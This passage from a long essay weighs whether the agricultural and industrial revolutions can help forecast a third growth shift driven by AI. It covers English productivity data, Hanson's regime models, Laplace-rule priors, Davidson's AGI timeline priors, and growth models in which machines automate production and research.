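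Christiano concluded that the farming era provides little evidence either way. He still favoured continuous acceleration because it seemed to him the simpler hypothesis and because growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better. He thought three exponentials fitted that period terribly. He also argued that anyone who dismisses ancient population figures as guesswork should be equally wary of the idea that history contains two revolutions, which comes from the same kind of guesswork.

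Garfinkel replied that growth would also have risen between 1500 and 1800 if a single transition had taken a few centuries. The world figures for those years aren't accurate enough to show the shape of the rise. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Much of the early growth may also have been a geographical accident, since potatoes and maize from the Americas let Europe and Asia feed many more people.

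He is right that world totals can't settle this. But good records from the country where industry began can show how quickly growth changed there.

### Productivity in England since 1250

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates English productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded numbers in English history. The Malthusian wage equation, w = α − βp, relates wages (w) to productivity (α) and population (p). If the slope β is known, productivity is α = w + βp.

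Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the slope from the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and killed a large share of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and found β = 0.70, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. With that slope, if population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62%, a factor of 2^0.7.

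Between 1300 and 1450, plagues cut the population in half and real wages rose substantially. Then population recovered and wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so there had been no lasting growth in productivity. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which can happen in this model only if productivity is growing.

The later acceleration looks dramatic in a model with only wages and population, but much smaller once the model includes capital and allows land to become less important. The table gives growth per decade in each version.

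| What the model includes | Before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and population | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital as well | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital and the shrinking role of land | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Land matters because it used to supply nearly all energy, as food, fodder and firewood. Coal reduced this dependence on land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before industrialization and by 0.29% in 1860. In a model that ignores this change, productivity has to jump hugely for wages to rise despite explosive population growth.

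Output grew just as much in either version, so the lower figure of 5% per decade doesn't mean that the economy itself changed less. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the escape from dependence on land could be called a form of productivity growth. But the size of the estimated jump depends heavily on the model. The first draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4% per decade before 1810 and 18% afterwards. An intermediate draft gave 3% before 1760 and 6% after 1770. By September 2024 the estimates were 2% and 5%. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) still find that growth began in 1600, at 2% per decade.

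The model allows growth to change twice. It estimates the first date from the data, with 1600 the most likely, although the simple version gives only a 60% chance that the change came before 1640. The second date, 1810, was chosen in advance. The results therefore can't show that growth jumped in 1810, because a gradual acceleration over several decades would also appear in the model as a break. The 95% ranges for growth even overlap slightly, at 1–4% per decade before 1800 and 3–8% after 1810.

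### Output and the revised industrial revolution

A second group of economic historians measured output itself. They counted crops and animals using manor accounts, the inventories of dead farmers' estates and modern farm records, then added estimates for industry and services. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, extended the series back to the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of 1086. He found that output per person grew by 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. It slightly more than doubled in each period, though the first lasted 614 years and the second 170.

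Growth before 1700 came in bursts. *British economic growth* finds that growth averaged 0.20% a year from 1270 to 1700 and was strongest during the Black Death and in the second half of the seventeenth century. The earlier burst is consistent with the finding that productivity was flat before 1600, because output per person rose after the plague as fewer people shared the same land. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) compare several European countries and reject the old view that economies were stagnant before industrialization.

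Output per person grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than in the decades after the Black Death. Broadberry explains that the earlier growth depended on a falling population, which could not go on for ever. Nineteenth-century Britain got richer while its population grew rapidly, so total output grew much faster than it had after the Black Death. He also found fewer and milder years of decline after 1700, and thinks the industrial revolution was more about avoiding setbacks than growing faster.

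Earlier historians had described a much sharper take-off, partly because of a mistake in weighting. The standard index of British industry, which Walther Hoffmann published in 1955, used data on only 56% of industrial output. To cover the rest, he scaled up all the industries he had data on. This nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which were growing far faster than the others. Suppose cotton and iron made up 10% of industry and grew by 8% a year while everything else grew by 1%. Industry as a whole would grow by 1.7%, but Hoffmann's method would give 2.25%.

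The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley independently found the error in the 1980s and revised growth during the industrial revolution downwards. Since the economy's nineteenth-century size was known, slower growth meant that it must already have been larger in the mid-eighteenth century, so some of the growth had happened earlier. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen 2010) largely confirmed the revision with annual data. In its series, the growth of industrial output accelerated from about 1740 to 1840, and services began to grow faster around 1780.

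These results show a gradual acceleration more than a sudden one. British output per person grew by 0.13% a year before 1700, 0.48% from then until 1870, and about 1.6% in the twentieth century by the figures Christiano cited. The growth rate rose most after the period people usually call the industrial revolution.

The choice of goods also affects how sudden the change looks. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Anton Howes, a historian of invention, described a comparison by the economic historian Gregory Clark. Measured by what a medieval farm labourer bought, living standards peaked in the Middle Ages, fell, and did not pass that peak until the nineteenth century, but measured by what a middle-class American buys today, they improved steadily from about 1500. Howes also noted that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly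 have raised total output, because most of the economy was agriculture.

It is less clear whether the industrial revolution was a break in world growth. Output in 1820 was near the top of the range that Roodman's model predicted, which suggests a break. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the industrial revolution falls almost exactly on trend when doubling times are plotted against world product. AI Impacts calls this check very crude and takes no considered view.

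### Coal and the other causes

The causes of the industrial revolution matter here because a change with a single trigger is more likely to be abrupt than one with many causes spread over centuries. Coal is the most obvious candidate. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, and the growth rates below are calculated from them.

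| Period | Coal's share at the start | Coal, growth per year | Other energy, growth per year | Total, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 11% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1700–1750 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1750–1800 | 61% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1800–1850 | 79% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Coal use was already growing by nearly 2% a year before 1700. Total energy use grew slowly at first because coal was a small part of it, then grew faster as coal's share increased. Hanson's first model produces a jump in the same way. But coal use also accelerated after 1750, so coal's growing share explains only part of the faster growth. Neither change was sudden, and people had been burning coal in place of wood for generations before steam engines became important.

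Robert Allen argues that cheap coal and high wages together made the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the coke furnace profitable in Britain before they were profitable elsewhere. On this theory, the take-off could be fairly quick, since many inventions may become profitable at around the same time. But the high wages depended on growth in the seventeenth century, so the causes he describes also began long before the factories.

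Other historians emphasize institutions. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 secured property rights by making the Crown share power with Parliament and the courts. In the simple model, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680, which is evidence against this theory, though the same model gives a 27% chance that growth began after 1680. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson's account fits the dates better. They argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them through the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution.

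Bouscasse and colleagues list further changes in the relevant period, including cheaper books, wider literacy, Henry VIII's sale of monastic land, and the growth of London from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. If one of the political revolutions had caused the shift to faster growth, the growth rate should have jumped soon after it. In the simple model, productivity grew by 3.2% per decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680, and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810.

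Few historians name a single technological breakthrough as the trigger. In most accounts, earlier changes in trade, wages, law or culture led to the famous machines, which then sped up growth further. This weakens any direct analogy with AI, in which one technology would start the shift. These accounts don't rule out a sudden shift, because slow causes can accumulate until they reach a threshold.

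Historians also disagree about how unusual Europe was when industry began. Christiano thought that its technology was unprecedented by 1700, and that the industrial revolution therefore continued an acceleration already under way. Another participant replied that northern Europe had been a backwater in the year 1000 and had grown partly by catching up. He cited military historians who find only a small gap between European and Chinese weapons in the 1600s. If the gap in other technologies was equally small, Britain's later lead over China looks more abrupt.

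### Sudden compared with what

Neither revolution was sudden compared with a human lifetime. In Hanson's fitted model, the main part of the transition to farming takes about 2,400 years, or more than 30 lifetimes of 70 years. In England, productivity started growing in 1600 and grew faster after 1810, 210 years or three lifetimes later. The transition should look sharpest in England, where industry began.

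Some countries that industrialised later did change within a lifetime. Garfinkel gives South Korea as an example of growth that surged once an obstacle was gone. But South Korea could import machines and methods that Britain had taken generations to develop. Its speed shows how fast known technology can spread, but it isn't evidence that a new growth regime can first appear within a few decades.

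Both revolutions still look fairly quick compared with the doubling time of the economy before them. This is the only sense of "sudden" that the evidence supports for both, and the support is weak because the result depends on which doubling time is used. The English industrial transition took 210 years, which is 23% of Hanson's 909-year doubling time for the farming economy, but nearly two doubling times at Britain's own growth rate of about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781. The transition to farming took about 1% of a doubling time if the number of foragers doubled every 224,000 years, as Hanson estimates, but 24% if it doubled every 10,000 years, the alternative that Erdil mentions.

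This uncertainty also affects estimates of how long the next transition would take, if there is one. If the foraging doubling time was 10,000 years, the farming and industrial transitions each took almost the same fraction of the doubling time before it. The same fraction of today's 20-year doubling time would be between four and five years. If the foraging doubling time was 224,000 years, the doubling time fell about 250-fold between the two transitions, while their length fell only 11-fold. A power law through those two points gives a next transition of about 40 years. A curve through two points is not reliable, but the comparison shows that the claim that the next transition would take only a few years depends partly on how quickly foragers multiplied, for which there is hardly any evidence.

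## How far two past shifts can date the next one

If the agricultural and industrial revolutions were the same kind of event, the amount of growth between them might help to date a third. Hanson tried this in the May 2000 version of his paper. He assumed that the industrial regime would last for about as many doublings as an earlier one. His dates for the next shift ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and on what he counted.

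### Hanson's dates

Hanson used both of his models, the sum of four exponentials and his preferred CES form. He measured a regime's length both by how many times it doubled world product and by how many times its own output doubled while it was the largest part of the economy. He compared industry with the earlier economic regimes and with the growth of animal brains, which had doubled in size about 16 times.

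| What industry is assumed to repeat | Sum of four exponentials | CES |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of world product in an earlier economic regime | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Doublings of brain size | 2162 | 2072 |
| Doublings of an earlier regime's own output | – | 2067 or 2075 |
| The same, compared with brain size | – | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when he wrote. The CES model gave 1976 and 1996 because world product had already doubled more times under industry than under foraging or farming. Four of the dates fall between 2066 and 2075, but this agreement is weak evidence because all ten come from the same 54 estimates of world product and assume that the length of some past regime will repeat.

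Hanson's earlier dates had varied just as much. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, dated 1 June 1998, Hanson (1998) used a theory of how people supply capital for investment to estimate that the shift was about a century and a half away. Four days later, in his message about growth regimes, he said it might come within about 50 years. Both forecasts relied on historical trends, so the difference of about 100 years comes from the method.

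He also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it had industry overtaking the old economy in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the new doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rates.

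This was a fairly easy test, because by 1900 industry had been growing for over a century and its effects were already in the data. The date was still off by 40 years, and anyone dating a shift that hasn't started has much less evidence. The stable doubling time is also less reassuring than it was in 2000, because growth since then has stayed far below that pace.

### Two shifts in 26 doublings

A simple calculation illustrates how much uncertainty two cases leave. It makes Erdil's assumption of a constant chance of a shift per doubling and leads to a formula of the same form, but it is not a published forecast. Hanson's CES figures up to 2000 give two shifts in 25.7 doublings (8.9 for foraging, 7.6 for farming and 9.2 for industry).

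The obvious estimate of the hazard rate is 2 ÷ 25.7, or about 8% per doubling. But two shifts could also easily have happened if the true rate were 3% or 20%, so a forecaster has to average over many possible rates. To do that, the forecaster has to give each rate a starting weight, and the usual choice of weights causes problems.

The usual choice is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (S + 1) ÷ (T + 2) after S successes in T trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The length chosen for a trial shouldn't affect the estimate, but the rule gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade if a trial is a decade and only 52% if a trial is a year.

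Their solution is to treat time as continuous and give each hazard rate λ a starting weight of 1/λ, which favours no particular unit of time. The chance of seeing two shifts in 25.7 doublings is proportional to λ² × e^(−25.7λ). Multiplying this by the starting weight leaves λ × e^(−25.7λ). The chance of getting through t more doublings without a shift is e^(−λt), and averaging this over all the weighted rates gives

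P(no shift within t doublings) = (25.7 ÷ (25.7 + t))²

The chance of a shift within one doubling, about 23 years at 3% growth, is therefore 7%. The median is nearly 11 doublings, or about 250 years. The 80% range runs from 1.4 to 56 doublings, or 33 to 1,300 years. Including the roughly one doubling since 2000 leaves the 7% unchanged and moves the median by less than half a doubling.

Even with more cases, the range would stay wide. A forecaster who knew that the hazard rate was exactly 2 per 25.7 doublings would still have an 80% range from 1.4 to 30 doublings, because an event with a constant chance per doubling can come early or late. The wider range's upper end of 56 doublings is also unrealistic, since that would multiply world product tens of quadrillions of times, and growth would almost certainly stop long before then. If growth stopped first, the next shift might never come.

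The result also depends on whether the record includes one imaginary extra event, which Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding so that the rule still works when nothing has happened yet. Adding it changes the exponent from 2 to 3, which raises the chance of another shift within one doubling to 11% and lowers the median to 6.7 doublings, or about 160 years. They warn that the extra event makes forecasts too aggressive when there is little evidence, as there is with only two shifts, and good reason to expect a long wait.

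The assumption of a constant chance may also be wrong. If it were right, the lengths of the regimes would vary a lot, and two of them would be as similar as 8.9 and 7.6 doublings only about 8% of the time. Perhaps shifts come at fairly regular intervals of about eight doublings. Industry has now lasted more than ten, so on that view the next shift is overdue. Hanson's dates of 1976 and 1996 reflect the same reasoning. But a similarity that would occur by chance 8% of the time is not strong evidence of regular intervals, especially as the 8.9 figure depends on a guess about how many people were alive two million years ago.

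### Years, doublings or output

The calculation measures time in doublings of world product. Other measures of time give very different forecasts from the same two shifts, using the same formula and 3% growth.

| What carries a constant chance of a shift | Past record | Chance within 23 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year since 2 million BCE | 2 million years | 0.002% | 830,000 years |
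| Each year since 10,000 BCE | 12,000 years | 0.4% | 5,000 years |
| Each doubling of world product | 25.7 doublings | 7% | 250 years |
| Each unit of output | all output so far | up to 75% | 12 years or more |

The last row follows Hanson's suggestion that a larger economy makes more attempts at a new growth regime, so it measures history by total output. At a steady growth rate, the total produced to date would double within 23 years, and the formula gives a 75% chance of a shift in that time. The actual chance is somewhat lower because growth was slower in the past, which makes the total already produced larger than steady growth would imply.

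A clock that counts calendar years since 2 million BCE gives a year with 10,000 people alive the same weight as a year with 8 billion. A clock that counts output gives most of the weight to the period since the industrial revolution began, which has produced most of the world's output so far without bringing a third shift. Counting doublings is a reasonable compromise, and it makes the past regimes look similar in length. But that similarity is a reason to count doublings only if regimes should have similar lengths, which is part of what the calculation is meant to determine.

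Measuring time in doublings rather than in years since 10,000 BCE multiplies the estimated chance of a shift within 23 years by about 19. Two events are too few for any statistical method to show which measure is right, so the choice depends on a theory of what causes shifts.

### Whether the shifts belong together

A critic can object that the agricultural and industrial revolutions are too different to form a reference class. Farming increased how much food land could produce, while industry gave people new sources of energy and methods of production. A doctor who had seen one case of pneumonia and one broken leg would learn little by averaging their recovery times. A third revolution caused by AI would differ from both, because machines would do some of the inventing.

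The number of shifts to count is also unclear. If the industrial revolution was part of a longer acceleration, as much of the English evidence suggests, perhaps only farming counts. Others might add the rise of cities or the invention of writing. With the same 25.7 doublings, counting one shift gives a 4% chance of another shift within the next doubling and a median wait of about 600 years. Counting three gives 11% and about 160 years.

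Farming arose more than once, which partly answers the objection. World totals don't show this, but Kremer's comparison of isolated regions shows that people in the Americas took up farming without help from the Old World. Separate populations made the same change after a very long time as foragers, which suggests that shifts have causes that can repeat. But it also counts against shifts happening at random with a constant chance, since it seems more likely that both populations had reached similar conditions. A forecaster would then do better to find out what those conditions were than to count doublings.

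Rejecting the reference class doesn't justify confidence that growth will stay near 3%, since that forecast also relies on a short record. The objection justifies a wider range and a greater readiness to change it. The 7% is best seen as a reason to start above zero.

### A prior for AI instead of growth

Another approach uses the history of AI research to estimate when AGI will arrive. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears how much work and computing power have gone into the field, and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a person doing the same work.

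Applying Laplace's rule to the years since 1956 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Davidson therefore chooses a lower starting chance. If it is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance in the next year is

1 ÷ (N + n)

With N at 300, the chance of AGI arriving in 2021, after 64 years of failure, was 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance by 2036. Those 64 years barely lower the estimate, because someone who began with 1 in 300 would not have expected success in that time anyway. Anyone whose estimate is far below 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

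He chooses N by comparing AGI with several kinds of past achievement, none of which he considers strong evidence:

- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years, and suggests a starting chance between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50. He thinks this group is the most relevant, though it leaves out projects that failed.
- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. The data are good, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.
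- **Developments that transformed work and society.** He assumes there have been two, and that their chance rises with the pace of technological progress. This puts the starting chance below 1 in 130, since AGI can't be more likely than transformative developments in general.

This method uses the two past transformations only to set an upper limit on the yearly chance, and bases the rest of the estimate on other evidence. That seems a better use of two cases than calculating a date from them. The hazard rate for a growth shift, 2 in 25.7 doublings, coincidentally also works out at about 1 in 300 a year.

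The choice of clock matters here too, though less than it does for growth. In Davidson's central estimates, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts calendar years, 8% if he counts each 1% increase in the total work AI researchers have done, and 15% if he counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. The last two estimates are higher because the field has grown unusually quickly. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades, while American research as a whole grew by about 4%. Davidson's average over the clocks, which gives some weight to AGI being impossible, is an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

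He also considers starting the count in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to save themselves work. If every year counts equally, the chance by 2036 falls to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly in ancient times, so he gives those years less weight, based on population, economic growth or technological progress. All three versions give about 3%, closer to the 4% he gets by starting in 1956. Weighting years this way would also help anyone using the time between past growth shifts to date the next one.

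A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the method, thought the method useless because AGI has no clear "first trial" whose chance anyone could estimate. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* objects, as others often do, that such rules treat trials as independent, although improving technology should make success more likely over time. Davidson tested this second complaint by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. This model gave a much lower yearly chance of AGI at first, but after a few decades it agreed with the original to within a factor of two, because nobody knows how many steps remain. That answers the complaint reasonably well if we ignore how good AI has become, but AI's current abilities are some evidence of how many steps remain.

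Measuring time differently can easily give a much earlier date. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suggested measuring it by the number of people who take an interest in when AI will arrive. If that number grows exponentially, half of these people live within the last doubling before AI arrives, so a randomly chosen one should expect it soon. This argument deserves little weight because the number could double for reasons unrelated to how close AGI is.

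### Updating on evidence from AI

A weak prior can change a lot when direct evidence arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a shift is near divided by its probability if no shift is near. A 7% chance of a shift within one doubling is odds of about 1 to 12.6. If the recent progress of AI is ten times as likely when a shift is near as when none is, the odds become 10 to 12.6, a probability of 44%.

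| Prior clock | Before the evidence | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 10,000 BCE | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% | 28% |
| Doublings of world product | 7% | 14% | 44% | 89% |

With a ratio of 10, the prior still matters a great deal. Someone who counts in years stays at 4%, while someone who counts in doublings is near even odds. With a ratio of 100, both would take an early shift seriously.

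A ratio of 10 is hard to justify. Doctors can estimate how much a positive test should change a diagnosis by comparing the results of sick and healthy patients. Forecasters can't compare worlds that are near a growth shift with worlds that aren't, so they have to judge how likely the evidence would be in each case. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI progress like that of the past few years would be 50% likely if a shift were near. If one thinks it would be 5% likely otherwise, the ratio is 10. If the other thinks it would be 25% likely, the ratio is 2 and the chance of a shift within one doubling is only 14%.

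Longer time horizons, higher test scores and rising revenue at AI companies all partly reflect the same improvement in AI models, so treating them as independent evidence counts that improvement more than once. If each favours an early shift by a factor of three and they are independent, the combined ratio is 27 and the chance of an early shift rises to 68%. If all three measure the same fact, the ratio stays at three and the chance is 19%.

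### Who can judge the ratio

AI researchers know what the systems can do and where progress might stall. But the second probability, how often a technology improves this fast without changing the growth rate of the whole economy, is a question about economic history.

The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that much of the disagreement about AI's future rests on questions that nobody can settle scientifically. They divide the debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt that it will. They think the two camps differ mainly over three such questions: whether intelligence needs a biological basis, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and whether technology will keep accelerating.

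People can seem to disagree about AI when they are only forecasting over different periods. Fisher and Severini note that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years. By the formula above, the chance of a growth shift is about 3% over ten years and 26% over a century. Someone studying the next decade could reasonably ignore a shift that someone studying the next hundred years treats as a serious possibility, even if both accept the same hazard rate.

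Beliefs about the long-term course of technology are harder to reconcile. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 or earlier. The inventor Ray Kurzweil likewise thinks overall progress stays exponential, because a new technology takes over as each one levels off. Theodore Modis, his long-standing critic, expects overall progress to level off in an S-curve. Modis's approach has also produced a wrong forecast. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

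Expert surveys may reflect these assumptions too. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys instead, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents had absorbed the same ideas. They note that one survey had a response rate of only 31%, and that about 68% of its respondents came from conferences its creators ran. If they are right, anyone who uses such a survey to update a prior based on accelerating growth counts the belief in acceleration twice.

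They conclude that debates about AI's future need a wider idea of who counts as an expert. This is convincing for the second half of the ratio, where knowing how AI works helps little. But they go too far in treating trajectory as beyond evidence. Adams and Modis both made predictions that turned out wrong. Forecasters can also publish both probabilities behind their ratio before the next year's results arrive, so that others can check at least some of their reasoning.

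We can also roughly estimate the second probability from history. Electricity, cars and computers all improved quickly and changed how people lived, yet output per person in the United States kept growing by about 2% a year. Important technologies have therefore often progressed rapidly without a growth shift. To justify a ratio of 10 or more, we would need evidence that AI differs from those technologies in a way that matters for growth, and rising test scores alone aren't enough to show that.

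## Whether AI could start a new growth regime, and how fast

Electricity, cars and computers each took over some kinds of work and left the rest to people. AI would differ if, combined with robots, it could do nearly all human work, including the research that improves machines. Most economic models of that situation predict much faster growth. Economists disagree far more about the period before then, when people still do some essential tasks. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with predictions of growth above 30% a year.

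### An argument that doesn't need the past

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers the possibility that better data would show growth hardly accelerated within each era. He could then no longer use Roodman's projection of infinite output this century, but he would still have the theoretical case for explosive growth, which comes from mainstream growth models. He thinks his overall argument would be somewhat less solid, since it is easier to believe in a feedback loop that has operated before.

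He also uses history to answer critics who say that explosive growth would break a long pattern of steady growth, and that anyone predicting it therefore needs very strong evidence. He replies that growth has risen enormously before. This is true on either reading of the past, since it requires only that growth is far faster now than it was in 1500, which nobody disputes.

Davidson's 2021 report gives three arguments that AI could cause explosive growth, two of which depend on long-run history. One extends the population-and-ideas loop, with AI systems in place of people. Another is that growth has risen before for reasons nobody fully understands. The third uses models of the recent period of steady growth, which typically predict explosive growth once they are changed to assume that capital can replace labour very effectively. Someone who distrusts every estimate of ancient output can still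 accept this third argument.

Economists have not usually forecast explosive growth. In the survey that Davidson considers the best available, every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, had seen growth figures only for the twentieth century, and were not asked about AI. Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is "plausible but far from certain".

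### Why returns stop diminishing

A business that keeps adding machines usually gains less from each one. A bakery with ten bakers benefits a lot from its first few ovens, but the fiftieth stands idle because nobody is free to use it. For the same reason, investment alone can't keep an economy growing, and in standard models long-run growth comes from better technology and more workers. If robots could bake, the owner could buy robots as well as ovens. Doubling both would then double output, however many there already were.

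Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, illustrate this with the extreme case in which machines can do everything people do:

output = m × K + n × L

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and m and n are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. Machines can also build machines. If people invest a share i of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the number of machines eventually grows at the rate

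i × m − d

Labour does not appear in this expression, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. As machines multiply, labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages may rise or fall.

Trammell and Korinek expect a radical acceleration under almost any standard assumptions, but its speed depends heavily on m. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that investment takes 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and the capital stock is worth two and a half years of output. Each dollar of capital therefore goes with 40 cents of output a year. If machines working without people also produced 40 cents per dollar, growth would be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, no faster than today.

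To reach Davidson's 30% threshold at the same rate of investment, a dollar of machines would have to produce $1.75 a year. Raising annual output per dollar of machines from 40 cents to $1.75 would take about 75 years if it grew by 2% a year, or about 15 years if it grew by 10%. So automating production removes a limit on growth, but growth becomes explosive only when machines can produce enough to cover the cost of replacing them very quickly.

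Natural resources could bring diminishing returns back, since nobody can manufacture more land. Trammell and Korinek think this would slow growth less than critics expect. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. If land kept a 5% share of income and machines did all the work, long-run growth would be the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05, rather than by about two-thirds as it is today. Progress that now supports 2% growth would then support about 27%.

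Economic history can be read as a series of jumps between steady growth rates or as one continuous acceleration, and in theory AI could produce either pattern. If m is constant, or if land is a limit, growth settles at a new and much higher rate, as it does in Hanson's model. If m keeps rising and nothing else is scarce, growth keeps accelerating.

Trammell and Korinek point out that full automation could arrive even without rapid progress in AI. As long as people can build machines that do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. That could take a very long time, and the argument doesn't give a date.

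### When machines do the research

Machines could also take over research while people continue to make most goods. Trammell and Korinek analyse this with a standard equation for technological progress:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and c is a constant. When λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With human researchers, long-run technology growth is λ/β times population growth. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/β at about one third, so population growth of 1% a year would support technology growth of only about 0.33% a year. Progress has been faster than that because a growing share of people have gone into research.

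If machines replace the researchers, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. The growth rate of technology becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β. If λ/β is one third, this feedback is too weak to sustain growth with a constant population. With a growing population, it would raise long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

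Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would be enough for explosive growth. By this calculation, he is right only if the returns to research are considerably higher than the economy-wide estimate, as they are in some fields. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, growing about five times as fast as the workforce behind it, which suggests a ratio near 5. In software, the computation needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year, and the number of researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than this gain in efficiency, so the ratio is probably above one.

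AI could produce a temporary boom even if the feedback is too weak to sustain it. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This capacity has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years. A temporary boom could have a permanent effect if the virtual researchers used it to develop machines that can do the rest of the economy's work.

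### The condition for explosive growth

In practice, machines would probably do part of the production and part of the research at the same time. Suppose output is proportional to A × K^α, and the growth rate of technology to K^ξ ÷ A^β. The exponents α and ξ measure how strongly output and research respond to more capital. If capital keeps pace with output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually brings 1 ÷ (1 − α) per cent more capital, which speeds up research by ξ ÷ (1 − α) per cent. Meanwhile the improvement has made further progress β per cent slower. Growth is explosive if the gain is larger than the loss:

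ξ ÷ (1 − α) > β

The table applies this condition to an economy where capital's share of income starts at one third and machines take over the same fraction of human tasks in production and research. The last column is a rough calculation from the estimates of λ/β, which Trammell and Korinek cite.

| Evidence on the returns to research | λ/β | Tasks that machines must take over |
|---|---|---|
| Economy as a whole | 1/3 | 67% |
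| Adjusted for the falling average ability of researchers | 3/5 | 53% |
| Semiconductors | 5 | 12% |

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine research sectors with different returns in one model. Progress in one sector raises productivity in the others. For example, better chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

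The column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks automated, if automation is equal across sectors. Automating 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating a task in making final goods.

In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. The formula for the time to infinity is 1 ÷ (B × g). If the whole economy started at 3% growth, reaching infinity in six years would require a B of about 5.6, ten times Roodman's estimate. But the efficiency of AI software has been roughly tripling each year, a continuous growth rate of about 110%, and at that rate a B of 0.15 is enough. This one-variable calculation is only approximate, but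 it shows why the loop can be so fast if it starts in software.

A forecast that growth will become explosive in this mathematical sense does not imply an abrupt shift. Davidson and colleagues warn that if the feedback is only slightly above the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge.

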